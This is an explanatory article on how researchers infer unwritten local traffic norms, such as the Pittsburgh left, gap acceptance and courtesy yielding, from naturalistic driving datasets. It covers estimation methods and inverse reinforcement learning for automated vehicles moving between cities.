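# Learning unwritten traffic norms from driving data and moving them between cities

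## Unwritten traffic norms and the data that record them

Unwritten traffic norms are driving practices that local drivers follow and expect of each other, though no traffic code states them. They govern how small a gap in traffic a driver may enter, who goes first where a street narrows, when a driver with the right of way gives it up, and similar matters. People learn these norms by driving in a place for a while. Automated vehicles need another way to learn them, so researchers try to infer them from recordings of everyday traffic. Robotaxi companies that expand from city to city also need to know whether norms learned in one place hold in the next.

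In a well-known example from Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, the first driver in line at a red light turns left as soon as the light turns green, crossing the path of the oncoming cars before they set off. The Los Angeles Times, in *Could the ‘Pittsburgh left’ help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021), called this manoeuvre "technically illegal but widespread". Under section 3322 of the state's vehicle code, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Vehicle turning left*, the turning driver must yield to any oncoming vehicle "so close as to constitute a hazard". Many oncoming drivers still let the turning car go. They typically signal their consent with a wave or a flash of the headlights, according to Pittsburgh Magazine's *When Can You Make a Pittsburgh Left?*. The magazine tentatively traces the habit to old streets without left-turn lanes, where one car waiting to turn holds up everybody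 behind it.

Some people object to the practice. Spotlight PA reports the complaint that drivers hurrying through the turn fail to consider people crossing the street, and a driving-school owner warned in Pittsburgh Magazine that where there are two oncoming lanes, only one of the two drivers may have waved. But Bryan Salesky, then chief executive of the automated-driving company Argo AI, told the Los Angeles Times that a robot car must be aware of such local habits because people will get angry at one that drives unnaturally. Argo closed in 2022, but other companies face the same problem. In September 2026, Waymo was testing its robotaxi software on the city's streets with a safety driver behind the wheel and did not yet have state permission to operate without one, according to WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026).

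### Why a norm is more than an average

A written rule is a requirement in traffic law or on a sign, signal or road marking. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) contrasts legal norms with social norms. The state lays down legal norms explicitly, along with the penalties for breaking them. Social norms grow out of long interaction and usually have no identifiable beginning, and people enforce them informally, through praise, shaming or ridicule. Whether people follow a social norm also depends partly on what others do, so "everyone else does it" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm but a poor one for breaking a moral norm.

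The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out Bicchieri's account, in which a person conforms to a social norm because she expects others to behave in a certain way (an empirical expectation) and believes that they think one ought to (a normative expectation). These beliefs distinguish a shared rule of fairness from a habit like brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everybody has but which does not depend on anyone else.

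In the Pittsburgh left, local drivers care whether the oncoming driver invited the turn. A tally of how often left-turning cars go first would miss this distinction, because it would count invited and uninvited turns alike. In 2016 Le'Veon Bell, then a running back for the Pittsburgh Steelers, complained on Snapchat about a driver who had turned in front of him without an invitation. "I never gave you the blinkers!" he said, as quoted by Pittsburgh Magazine. *Sharing social space with strangers*, a study based on ten Australian focus groups, found a similar pattern in ordinary road courtesy. Participants expected courtesy to be mutual, acknowledged it with a wave, and described how they responded to drivers who broke the informal rules.

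Individual style is a separate matter. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (Beale and Ali, 2025), which uses "normative" to mean typical, analyses SHRP 2, an American study that put recording equipment in volunteers' cars. When following another car on roads with a 65 mph limit, drivers aged 16 to 19 were less than 1.5 seconds behind it for about 48% of the miles, compared with about 30% for drivers aged 65 to 69. Two cities could therefore differ in average following distance just because one has younger drivers. The same teenagers drove roughly 77% of their miles on these roads at between 0 and 15 mph over the limit. This is a regular departure from the written rule, but speed records cannot show whether other drivers expect it or would resent somebody who kept to 65.

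Research on automated vehicles has partly adopted this idea of expectation. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) defines socially compliant driving as predictable behaviour that meets the expectations of surrounding road users, including informal rules. There is some experimental evidence that a vehicle's average courtesy is not all that matters. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), people in a virtual-reality driving simulator met automated cars that always yielded, never yielded, or responded in a familiar way to what the participant did. They had better experiences with the responsive car. Because a simulator carries no risk of a real collision, the result is better evidence of what drivers find agreeable than of what they would do on the street.

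### Three ways of recording traffic

Researchers mostly study norms through naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary traffic made without instructing the drivers. They use these recordings to extract trajectories, the positions and speeds of each road user over time. The sensor's location considerably affects what they can learn from a trajectory.

Instrumented private cars give the fullest picture of individual drivers. Between 2010 and 2013, SHRP 2 recorded more than 34 million miles from around 3,500 drivers at six US sites, or nearly 10,000 miles each. The equipment logged speed, pedal position, location and acceleration, along with forward radar and four video feeds. Researchers can follow one driver of known age across many roads, which gives them some hope of distinguishing personal style from local custom. However, the data mostly omit the surrounding traffic. Forward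 radar detects the car ahead but not the one behind whose driver had to brake. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out in *INTERACTION Dataset* that when a fleet carries only GPS, it is hard to tell whether two vehicles were interacting, because the data leave out the vehicles around them.

A camera on a drone, mast or building records every road user in view and can record thousands of passes through the same junction. For *The DLR Urban Traffic Dataset (DLR-UT)*, Schicktanz, Klitzke and colleagues collected 32,296 trajectories at a single German junction in one day, along with the state of the traffic lights, the weather and the condition of the road. This repetition shows that drivers in nearly identical situations do different things. But the camera records nothing outside the frame, and the drivers are anonymous. Files of positions and speeds also leave out the wave or flashed headlights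 that make a Pittsburgh left polite. Even if these signals were recorded, they would have to be interpreted locally. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review that relies partly on blogs, reports that a double flash can mean thanks or yielding in Hungary and a warning in Italy.

Finally, automated vehicles record traffic with cameras and lidar (laser range-finding) as they drive through it. They cover many kinds of road over long periods. But they observe from within the traffic, so a parked van may hide the pedestrian another driver is slowing for, and they may rarely pass the same spot often enough to show the range of local behaviour. Most of these datasets also mix manual and automated driving (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*), so a model that copies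 them may pick up the habits of an earlier automated driving system.

### The main datasets

Much of the research uses a few public datasets. NGSIM, which the US Federal Highway Administration recorded in 2005 and 2006, covers two California freeways for 45 minutes each, along with two city streets. Zhan and colleagues describe it as the most popular dataset for studying driver behaviour, but note persistent measurement errors and little variety. highD (2018) contains about 16.5 hours of drone recordings of some 110,000 vehicles on German motorways near Cologne. Its companion inD (2020) covers four junctions in Aachen and includes cyclists and pedestrians among its roughly 11,500 road users.

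INTERACTION (2019) was explicitly designed to capture different driving cultures. Its drone recordings come from the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria, and the whole collection covers about 40,000 vehicles at roundabouts, merges and junctions. It includes near-collisions and one slight collision. Zhan and colleagues chose busy sites and rush hours to record as many close encounters as possible in a short time. This makes the dataset very useful for studying negotiation, but its averages should not be used to represent ordinary driving in the four countries.

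nuPlan, from the robotaxi developer Motional, contains 1,282 hours of city driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, first released in 2021. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention the "custom precedence patterns for left turns in Pittsburgh" among the things it captures. There are two reasons for caution on precisely this point. The company told its own operators to drive naturally and safely along known routes, so only the traffic around them is naturalistic in the strict sense. The team also worked out the colour of each traffic light from the movement of the cars, taking vehicles that slowed or stood at the stop line as a sign of red. A driver who waits at a green light to let somebody turn looks, to such a method, rather like a driver waiting at a red one. It is at least possible that some of the courtesy disappears in the labelling.

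The Waymo Open Motion Dataset (2021) contains 574 hours of data that Waymo's vehicles recorded in six US cities, divided into more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each.

*Robusto-2* (2026), a newer cross-border study, compares how people from Lima and New York City and AI models that interpret video answered the same questions about driving scenes, such as who has the right of way or how well an automated vehicle would cope on a scale of one to ten. For one New York clip, Google's Gemini gave ratings close to those of both groups of people but referred to a traffic light that did not exist. Unlike trajectories, these answers offer some evidence of what people expect, but they do not measure gaps or speeds.

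### How a model learns from drivers

Imitation learning is the most direct method. The model receives a scene, predicts what the recorded driver did with the steering and speed, and adjusts until its predictions match. A model trained on Pittsburgh junctions might learn to turn left early. If the data don't record the headlight flash, it might equally learn to do so when the oncoming driver hasn't flashed to invite the turn. Karnchanachari and colleagues describe a more general weakness, which is that small errors accumulate and carry the vehicle into situations that no recorded driver was in, so the model has nothing to copy. Researchers often try to reduce this problem by adding artificially altered examples to the training data.

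Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward, a score for what drivers seek and avoid, that would make their recorded behaviour a sensible choice. It then uses the score to rank the paths open to the vehicle. If drivers in Pittsburgh give way, the method might infer that a two-second delay matters little to them compared with a blocked street. But several different rewards can usually explain the same behaviour, and they may rank the paths differently at an unfamiliar junction.

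A constraint is a limit on behaviour that applies whatever the goal, such as a minimum distance from a cyclist. To infer one, researchers assume they know roughly what drivers want, then look for actions that would have helped drivers but that they did not take. If no recorded driver turns left once the oncoming car has begun to roll, the turn may violate a constraint, or drivers may make it occasionally but not have done so while the camera was running.

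Self-play can train a driving model without recordings of human drivers. Copies of the model share a simulated road and improve by trial and error, with a reward for arriving and a penalty for crashing. They may well settle on an orderly way of determining who goes first, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it will match what drivers in Pittsburgh do.

### What a trajectory mixes together

Whichever method researchers choose, a trajectory records the outcome of many influences at once. For example, on one street in Braunschweig, Germany, the sidewalks widen on both sides, leaving room for one car at a time, and neither direction has priority. *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario* (Schuler, Quante and colleagues, 2022) studied video of 100 encounters there and found that the driver who arrived second went through first in 60% of them. Quante, Gimm and Schießl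 (2023) later analyzed 209 encounters at a road narrowing and found that direction of travel determined who went first more than order of arrival did. They concluded that an informal rule had developed at that location.

A side road just north of the narrowing may explain the Braunschweig pattern, which otherwise looks like a very clear case of a norm read from trajectories. Schuler and colleagues suggest that drivers from the north may have slowed down to check for traffic with priority from the right, which would let the driver from the south go through the narrowing first. Local drivers could then have come to expect this order, in which case the layout produced the norm. Or they could have no such expectation and simply react to the side road each time. The recorded positions might be identical in both cases, but a driver from the north who pressed on would be breaking a norm only in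 the first.

Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pittsburgh’s newly redesigned intersection is decidedly anti-Pittsburgh Left* describes a similar custom at a junction where the green arrow for left turns lasted only a few seconds. Several cars would often turn after the arrow had gone out, while oncoming drivers with a green light waited. It is difficult to say how much of this was Pittsburgh custom and how much was due to a badly timed signal.

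Traffic density, speed limits and vehicle type also affect which gaps drivers accept. A driver who has waited minutes at a busy roundabout, with a queue honking behind, may force a way into a gap that the same driver would have let pass on a quiet morning. Faster traffic covers more ground in each second of a gap, and a loaded lorry needs a longer gap than a small car. So if the critical gap (the gap that a driver accepts half the time) is shorter in one city than in another, the difference may come from the roads and traffic rather than from the drivers' norms. Zhan and colleagues reduced this problem by including roundabouts with similar yielding rules in the United States, Germany and China, but those roundabouts still differ in geometry and traffic.

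Researchers and developers disagree about how to use such mixed evidence when a vehicle moves to a new city. Some treat norms as local preferences that a model should learn afresh from each city's drivers. Others look for constraints that a model can learn once and carry over. Sceptics think an accurate map and a general driving model are nearly enough, because much of the difference between cities is in the roads themselves. Still others would write down the local rules for the vehicle to follow, leaving out habits that break the law.

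## How gap acceptance and yielding are measured

A camera above a junction can time each gap in main-road traffic that a waiting driver rejects and the one the driver finally accepts. Traffic engineers condense these recordings into one number, the critical gap, which helps them calculate how many cars a junction can handle. Developers of automated vehicles also need it, because their software requires a specific number of seconds. Traffic rules often tell drivers only to yield to oncoming traffic and go when it is safe, as Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022) point out in *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, so the behaviour of local drivers is the obvious source for that number. According to *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), the usual values for a driver coming out of a side road are about 6 seconds to cross the main road and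 about 4 seconds to merge into it.

### Three ways to estimate a critical gap

Researchers cannot directly observe a driver's critical gap, which is the shortest gap the driver would accept. If a driver rejects gaps of 3 and 4 seconds and then accepts one of 6 seconds, the critical gap is between 4 and 6 seconds. Estimation methods differ in how they handle this uncertainty.

Raff's method, from 1950, defines the critical gap as the point where two curves cross. One curve shows the share of accepted gaps that were shorter than a given length, and rises with that length. The other shows the share of refused gaps that were longer, and falls. For example, if 12% of accepted gaps were shorter than 4.6 seconds and 12% of refused gaps were longer, the critical gap would be 4.6 seconds. The method is simple enough that some researchers still use it, but it gives no answer if every accepted gap was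 longer than every refused one. It also pools all the gaps, ignoring which driver refused them.

The maximum likelihood method keeps the drivers separate. Troutbeck and Brilon, in *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, set out the steps:

1. For each driver i, note the largest refused gap, r_i, and the accepted gap, a_i. The driver's own threshold should lie between them.
2. Assume a shape for the spread of thresholds across all drivers. The usual choice is a log-normal distribution, which excludes negative gaps and leaves room for a few very cautious people.
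3. Let F(t) be the share of drivers whose threshold is below t. The probability that driver i's threshold lies in the right interval is then F(a_i) − F(r_i).
4. Multiply these probabilities across all drivers, and adjust the centre and width of the distribution until the product is as large as possible.

The critical gap is the mean of the resulting distribution. It is slightly longer than the gap that half of the drivers would accept, because the most cautious drivers raise the mean.

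Maximum likelihood estimates drivers' mean threshold accurately in simulation, where the true value is known. The National Academies' *Candidate Models*, part of an American project on junction capacity, describes a test in which researchers set the thresholds of simulated drivers and ran ten hours of traffic at each of 46 combinations of traffic volumes. The estimate was within 0.15 seconds of the true mean every time, however busy the main road was.

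The weak point of this method is its assumption that each driver has one fixed threshold for accepting a gap. Real drivers sometimes refuse a gap and then take a shorter one. The standard procedure classes such a driver as inattentive and changes the refused gap to just below the accepted one. Troutbeck and Brilon admit that consistent, identical drivers are unrealistic, but calculate that the assumption changes estimates of junction capacity by only a few percent. That makes the assumption reasonable for sizing a junction, but inconsistent drivers may be the interesting ones for somebody trying to learn a norm, since they may have lost patience or been waved through.

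The logit model has no fixed threshold. It gives the probability that a driver accepts a gap of g seconds:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1·g)))

Here b1 sets how steeply acceptance rises with each extra second, and b0 shifts the whole curve towards longer or shorter gaps. The probability is one half when b0 + b1·g = 0, so the critical gap is −b0/b1. Researchers can easily add terms for speed, weather or vehicle type, which makes the model attractive for automated driving.

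### Why cautious drivers count too often

A logit model needs both accepted and refused gaps. Including all of them is the simplest approach, but it gives cautious drivers too much weight because they refuse more gaps before accepting one. Suppose half the drivers in a town take any gap over 3 seconds and the other half wait for 6. If one driver of each type meets gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 7 seconds, in that order, the bold driver takes the first and the cautious driver refuses three before taking the fourth. Half of the town's drivers would accept a 4-second gap, but the data contain one acceptance and two refusals at 4 seconds, an acceptance rate of 33%. The fitted curve therefore makes the town look more cautious than it is.

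The error grows with traffic, because a busy road offers more short gaps for cautious drivers to reject. Ashworth, in *The Analysis and Interpretation of Gap Acceptance Data* (1970), used simulation to confirm a correction that shifts the acceptance curve toward shorter gaps by its variance multiplied by the flow on the main road. With a variance of 2 seconds squared, the critical gap falls by 0.4 seconds at 720 vehicles an hour and by 0.8 seconds at 1,440. Without the correction, a city with the higher flow could look 0.4 seconds more cautious than one with the lower flow, even if their drivers were identical.

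Another remedy is to use only one refused gap per driver, as maximum likelihood does. In the National Academies test, the estimate from a logit model fitted to both gaps and lags (a lag is the time between a driver reaching the line and the next car arriving) missed the true value and depended strongly on main-road traffic. The project's researchers strongly suspected that many of the published links between critical gaps and traffic volume, delay or road layout came from inconsistent estimation methods. Anyone comparing critical gaps from two cities should first check that the researchers estimated them in the same way.

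### A worked example with two cities

In an illustrative example, b1 is 1.2 per second in both cities. In City A, b0 is −6, so the critical gap is 6/1.2 = 5 seconds. In City B, b0 is −4.8, so the critical gap is 4.8/1.2 = 4 seconds.

| Gap offered | Accepted in City A | Accepted in City B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 8% | 23% |
| 4 s | 23% | 50% |
| 4.5 s | 35% | 65% |
| 5 s | 50% | 77% |
| 6 s | 77% | 92% |

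The cities differ most for gaps of 4.5 seconds, halfway between the two critical gaps. If a car that reproduces City A's curve moves to City B and meets a steady stream of 4.5-second gaps, it lets about 1.8 gaps go by on average before taking one, and waits roughly eight seconds. A City B driver lets about 0.5 go by and waits two and a half seconds. A car with a rigid 5-second threshold would not move until a gap of at least 5 seconds appeared.

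Peng and colleagues mention many complaints from Phoenix and San Francisco that automated vehicles took too long to turn left, and that some began turning into a safe gap and then braked hard. In most of the 105 crashes that companies testing automated vehicles reported to California in 2019, another driver rear-ended or sideswiped the automated vehicle. Peng and colleagues suspect that excessive caution contributed to some of these crashes. This is plausible, but crash counts do not show which gaps the vehicles refused or what the drivers behind expected.

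A car tuned to City B and moved to City A makes the opposite error. It takes 65% of the 4.5-second gaps, while local drivers take 35%, and oncoming drivers used to more room may have to brake. This is probably the worse error, since an overly cautious car mainly delays other people.

### The same second from other causes

Longer queues in City B could alone produce the one-second difference between the two cities if drivers accept shorter gaps the longer they wait. If each second of waiting adds 0.03 to the sum b0 + b1·g, a City A driver who has waited 40 seconds has a critical gap of (6 − 1.2)/1.2 = 4 seconds, the same as a City B driver who has just arrived.

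Some studies of roundabouts have found that drivers become impatient and accept shorter gaps the longer they wait. *Generalized gap acceptance models for unsignalized intersections* (Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes, 2018) includes this impatience in a model of queues, along with separate classes of driver. However, Peng and colleagues found that waiting time had no noticeable effect on left turns. Cautious drivers may explain part of the disagreement. They refuse more gaps, so they are over-represented among drivers who have waited a long time, and their caution could hide each driver's growing impatience.

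Peng and colleagues collected more than 5,000 accepted and refused gaps from a public webcam above a junction in Jackson, Wyoming, including about 2,000 on snowy days. In their logit models, the distance to the oncoming car predicted the driver's choice correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the time gap. Snow made no noticeable difference, but drivers who were creeping forward accepted shorter gaps than those who had stopped. For roundabouts, they used more than 22,000 decisions of their own and public drone data, and found that time and distance worked equally well. Their explanation is that a driver at a roundabout sees the other car move across the field of view and can judge its speed, whereas an oncoming car only appears to get larger.

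If drivers judge left turns by distance, a critical gap in seconds partly reflects traffic speed. A driver who wants 60 metres of clear road needs a 5-second gap when oncoming cars travel at 12 metres per second, but only a 4-second gap at 15. The Jackson result comes from a single junction, though, and older German work found the reverse, with longer critical gaps on faster roads. The National Academies project did not confirm the German finding.

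In the model from *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences* (2025), the driver compares a perceived gap, which may differ from the measured one, with a critical gap that depends on the types of both vehicles and on how long the wait feels. This is probably closer to how people decide, but cameras don't record how long a wait feels.

### Yielding to people on foot

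*Naturalistic Yielding Behavior of Drivers at an Unsignalized Intersection* (Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) studies how drivers slow down for others, using about four hours of the inD drone recordings from Aachen, Germany. The sample is 283 drivers selected at a junction with a zebra crossing: 211 who met nobody, 63 who yielded to pedestrians and 9 who yielded to cyclists. The study measures how long each driver took to slow from the highest speed on the approach to the lowest speed before the crossing.

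They then applied survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event. Here the event was reaching the lowest speed, so the survival curve shows the share of drivers still slowing after a given time. After six seconds, about 65% of drivers who yielded to pedestrians were still slowing, compared with under 15% of those who met nobody. Drivers slowed for an average of 4.59 seconds with nobody there, 7.15 seconds for pedestrians and 8.00 seconds for cyclists. Those who yielded to pedestrians began to slow about 43 metres away and came down to 1.3 metres per second, roughly walking pace.

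These raw averages are more useful than the accompanying regression, which holds the driver's lowest speed constant even though yielding consists mostly of slowing almost to a stop. The regression's coefficient for pedestrians is negative, which implies a shorter slowing time, but the text describes a longer one. The result for cyclists is based on nine cases. A developer could still use the averages to make a car slow down in a way that Aachen pedestrians would recognise. The study cannot show how often Aachen drivers yield, because it excluded drivers who didn't.

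Li, Klavins and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Built Environment Factors Influencing Driver Yielding Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, measured how often drivers yielded to pedestrians at 18 junctions without traffic lights in Minnesota. In the summer of 2021, they put cameras on poles and recorded each junction in daylight for one to two weeks. One trained person coded 3,314 encounters between a driver and a pedestrian from the video. Drivers yielded in 40.38% of them. The rate ranged from zero at two junctions, which had only 20 and 46 encounters, to 70.36% at the busiest, which had 840.

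Yielding rates varied very widely for a single state, and road markings account for much of the variation. The site figures work out to about 62% yielding across the six junctions with marked crosswalks and about 10% across the twelve without. But two of the marked junctions had rates below 20%, and one unmarked junction reached 43%. A researcher who filmed one junction in each of two cities could easily mistake the effect of crosswalk markings for a difference in driving culture.

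Li and colleagues also fitted a logit model to predict whether a driver would yield. Vehicle speed was the strongest predictor, with each additional mile per hour associated with about 21% lower odds of yielding. Fast drivers may be less willing or able to stop. But the researchers calculated speed from the time each car took to pass between two points at the junction, so some drivers may have been slow because they were already yielding. Nearby restaurants or bars were associated with more yielding, and large parking lots with less. The model correctly classified 88% of the encounters held back for testing. Because the researchers held back encounters rather than whole junctions, this figure doesn't show how well the model would do at a junction outside the 18 studied or in another city.

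### Car-following and merging

Peng and Huang (2019), in *Driving Etiquette*, wanted automated vehicles to drive like people in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used data from a long-running project that had equipped 2,800 cars, trucks and buses to broadcast their position and speed. They extracted 161,009 episodes of following another vehicle from 98 cars with forward-facing cameras. Drivers stayed an average of 1.42 seconds behind the vehicle in front on highways and 2.07 seconds on local roads. Free-flowing highway traffic went well above the posted limit, especially where the limit was low, while average speeds on local roads were very close to the limit.

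The cameras also recorded 422,249 occasions when another car moved into the lane ahead. Peng and Huang treat the space at that moment as a guide to the smallest gap drivers will accept when they change lanes. But the data contain no refused gaps, which makes it hard to estimate a critical gap. If drivers mostly moved into 3-second spaces, they might have refused 2-second ones, or the road might have been too empty for any to occur. The project did not measure yielding either. A driver who slowed down to let somebody in appears in the data only as a driver with a car ahead. Peng and Huang say data from other places would help test how far their results extend beyond Ann Arbor.

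Beale and Ali's 2025 summary of normative driving covers far more road, with 5.4 million trips from the SHRP 2 study. They cut each trip into tenths of a second, sorted these by speed, speeding, following distance, headway (the time behind the car ahead) and position in the lane, and added up the miles in each category. The tables make it easy to compare age groups or types of road, but they don't cover gap acceptance or yielding. Readers can't work out either one from the tables, because the summaries discard the order of events within a trip. Beale and Ali also don't separate the six American locations where the volunteers lived, so their published summaries can't show whether drivers in one place followed more closely than drivers in another.

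### Courtesy and legal duty

Courtesy yielding means letting another road user go first without being obliged to. To measure it, a researcher must know who had the right of way in each encounter, which most of these datasets do not record. At the Aachen zebra crossing, drivers are expected to yield to pedestrians, so the 63 cases mostly show drivers meeting an obligation. The cyclists had no cycle path there and used the pedestrian crossing, so some of the nine drivers who stopped for them may have done so out of courtesy.

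In Minnesota, Li and colleagues recorded whether drivers yielded but not whether the law required it, so their data mix courtesy with legal duty. A missing crosswalk marking doesn't show that yielding was optional, because a corner can legally be a crosswalk without paint. The 10% rate at unmarked junctions could therefore mean that drivers seldom yield as a courtesy or that they routinely ignore a legal duty. An automated vehicle that copied them would be impolite in the first case and might break the law in the second.

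Gap-acceptance studies usually establish who has priority, but they are poorly suited to measuring courtesy because they focus on the driver waiting at the stop line. That driver has a duty to yield, and refusing a short gap fulfils it. Courtesy would come from a driver on the main road who slows down to make room. In the gap-acceptance model that *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction* describes, vehicles with priority need to react only to vehicles ahead of them in their own lane, so this courtesy cannot occur. In real recordings, main-road drivers do slow down for others, which lengthens the gap. The analysis then records only that the waiting driver accepted a long gap, which could make drivers in a courteous city look cautious. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) instead makes courtesy a term in a driver's reward.

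The Braunschweig road narrowing suits this question better than any of these junctions because no priority rule there requires drivers to stop for oncoming cars. At ordinary junctions, researchers would have to code the signal state, the right of way and whether a pedestrian had already stepped into the road.

### What the measurements leave out

*Human decision-making at roundabouts*, a simulator study of where drivers look, describes entering a roundabout as a negotiation that often depends on visual contact. A trajectory contains only the outcome of that negotiation. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians who signalled with a hand. Two pedestrians could therefore stand at the same spot, with the same car approaching at the same speed, and get different responses because one of them waved.

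Files of positions and speeds contain no sound, so a driver who takes a 4-second gap because the car behind is honking looks the same as one who would have taken it anyway. If honking is common in a city, a model may learn to accept shorter gaps than drivers there would choose without it.

The data usually don't show why a driver refused a gap, either. The driver may have thought the gap was too short, or may have been looking at a phone and missed it. Even an accurate acceptance curve cannot separate these cases or show whether the people waiting behind thought the driver should have gone. Researchers could ask the drivers or film their faces and hands, but they can't do either with a drone high above the junction.

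## The view that norms are local preferences, learned from local drivers

Many researchers treat an unwritten norm as a set of preferences that drivers in one place share, such as how much they mind waiting, braking hard, or making someone else do either. Drivers in another city may weigh these things differently, and a car that moves there has to learn the difference from them.

The main argument for this view is that there is hardly any other source of evidence about the norms than local driving. No legislature wrote them down. Drivers follow them "oftentimes even without conscious awareness", according to *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), so they cannot simply describe them to an engineer. An engineer who set the preferences by hand would have to guess how many seconds of delay are as bad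 as one hard brake, and guess again for each city. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the "many hard-to-specify nuances" of driving as a reason to learn from recordings instead. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, likewise want to learn from real traffic what drivers try to optimise and give it to automated vehicles. A norm also exists only while local drivers follow it, so recordings from another city cannot establish what it is.

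The Australian focus groups described their rules of courtesy quite well in words, so calling behaviour the only evidence goes a little too far. But general agreement that drivers should let people merge is not enough to determine how many metres a car should leave.

Preferences should also transfer to new places better than copied actions, because a model of how drivers weigh delay against braking can score the options at a junction with a different layout.

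### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The usual way to learn such preferences comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It describes every trajectory a driver could take by a list of features, such as seconds of delay or the hardness of the braking, and gives each feature a weight. The probability that the driver takes trajectory ζ is then:

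P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

Here f(ζ) is the list of features, each summed along the trajectory ζ, and θ is the list of their weights. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the reward. Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

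To find the weights, the computer starts with a guess and compares the average features the formula predicts with those in the recordings. If real drivers braked less hard than predicted, it makes the weight on braking more negative. It repeats this until the averages match. Many probability distributions would match the recorded averages, and the method picks the one with maximum entropy, which includes no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

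Suppose an oncoming driver in Pittsburgh can wait, which delays the driver by 2 seconds, or go first, which delays the turning car and the queue behind it by a total of 10 seconds. The reward weights are −0.5 for each second of the driver's own delay and −0.1 for each second of other people's. Both options have a reward of −1, so the driver waits half the time. In a city where the weight on other people's delay is −0.2, going first has a reward of −2 and waiting still has a reward of −1, so the driver waits 73% of the time. With only two options, the formula is the same as the logit model of gap acceptance.

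The ratio of the two weights is the rate at which drivers trade their own time for other people's. Drivers in the first city will give up one second to save others five, while drivers in the second will do it to save others two and a half. The overall size of the weights measures how consistently people choose. Doubling both weights in the second city doesn't change the ratio, but it raises the share of drivers who wait from 73% to 88%.

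Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They could express the drivers' dislike of turns and of different kinds of road as a number of seconds. On trips not used for training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route. The gain is useful, but it concerns the routes drivers choose, not how they treat each other.

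Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the weights don't directly show anybody's motives. Ziebart and colleagues call the recovery of exact weights "ill-posed". Setting them all to zero, for instance, fits any behaviour, because it makes every trajectory equally good. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted weights to NGSIM highway recordings and found that a separate set for each driver predicted behaviour better than one set for everybody. A city's weights are therefore an average of personal styles and may not match any real driver. The average represents a norm only if local drivers also expect that behaviour of each other, which the formula doesn't test.

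### Courtesy as a cost to the other driver

Sun and colleagues give courtesy a precise definition. They work with costs, which are negative rewards, and let a driver's total cost include the trouble that the driver causes somebody else:

total cost = own cost + λ × courtesy cost

courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative)

The number λ sets how much the driver cares about causing trouble. Sun and colleagues consider three situations as the "alternative" for comparison: the automated car is absent, it does everything it can to help, or it carries on as it was. The driver gets no credit for leaving the other person better off than in the alternative. They base this on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which losses weigh more heavily than gains.

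The alternative used to measure courtesy can decide who goes first, which is very close to what a local norm decides. In one of their simulations, a person wants to turn right into the path of an automated car coming from the left. If the alternative is an absent or helpful car, the automated car would delay the person by going first, so a courteous car slows down. If the alternative is a car that carries on as it was, the person would have had to wait anyway, so the automated car goes first and still counts as courteous.

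To find out whether people drive this way, Sun and colleagues fitted the weights of two models to 100 left lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and tested them on another 53. The first model had features for speed, comfort, reaching the new lane and distance from nearby cars, and the second added the courtesy cost. On the test cases, the trajectories planned with courtesy were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues describe the gain as significant, but they show it only in a chart, so its size is hard to judge.

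The test on separate lane changes matters because, as they point out, an extra feature would improve the fit to the training data in any case. The result is reasonable evidence that these drivers acted as if they cared about the trouble they caused the driver behind. They may also have been protecting themselves, since a driver who cuts in too close risks a rear-end crash. The feature for distance from nearby cars covers part of this risk but ignores how fast the car behind is approaching, so some of the behavior attributed to courtesy could be fear of a collision.

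Each fitted weight also depends on which other features the model includes. With weights expressed relative to a weight of 1 for reaching the new lane, the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell from about 20,800 to 196 when courtesy was added, and the weight on smooth acceleration rose from 580 to about 67,000. The drivers and recordings were the same in both cases. Comparing drivers' preferences in two cities would therefore require exactly the same features in each, and even then an omitted feature could distort the comparison.

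Lane changes cannot show which of the three alternatives drivers have in mind, because under all three the driver behind would have carried on undisturbed. Recordings from one freeway also cannot show whether λ differs between places. Sun and colleagues doubt that a car should simply adopt what the method finds. The method yields a model of human drivers, they write, but "that might not be what we want the car to optimize for". A designer could choose a higher λ than human drivers have.

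### Social value orientation

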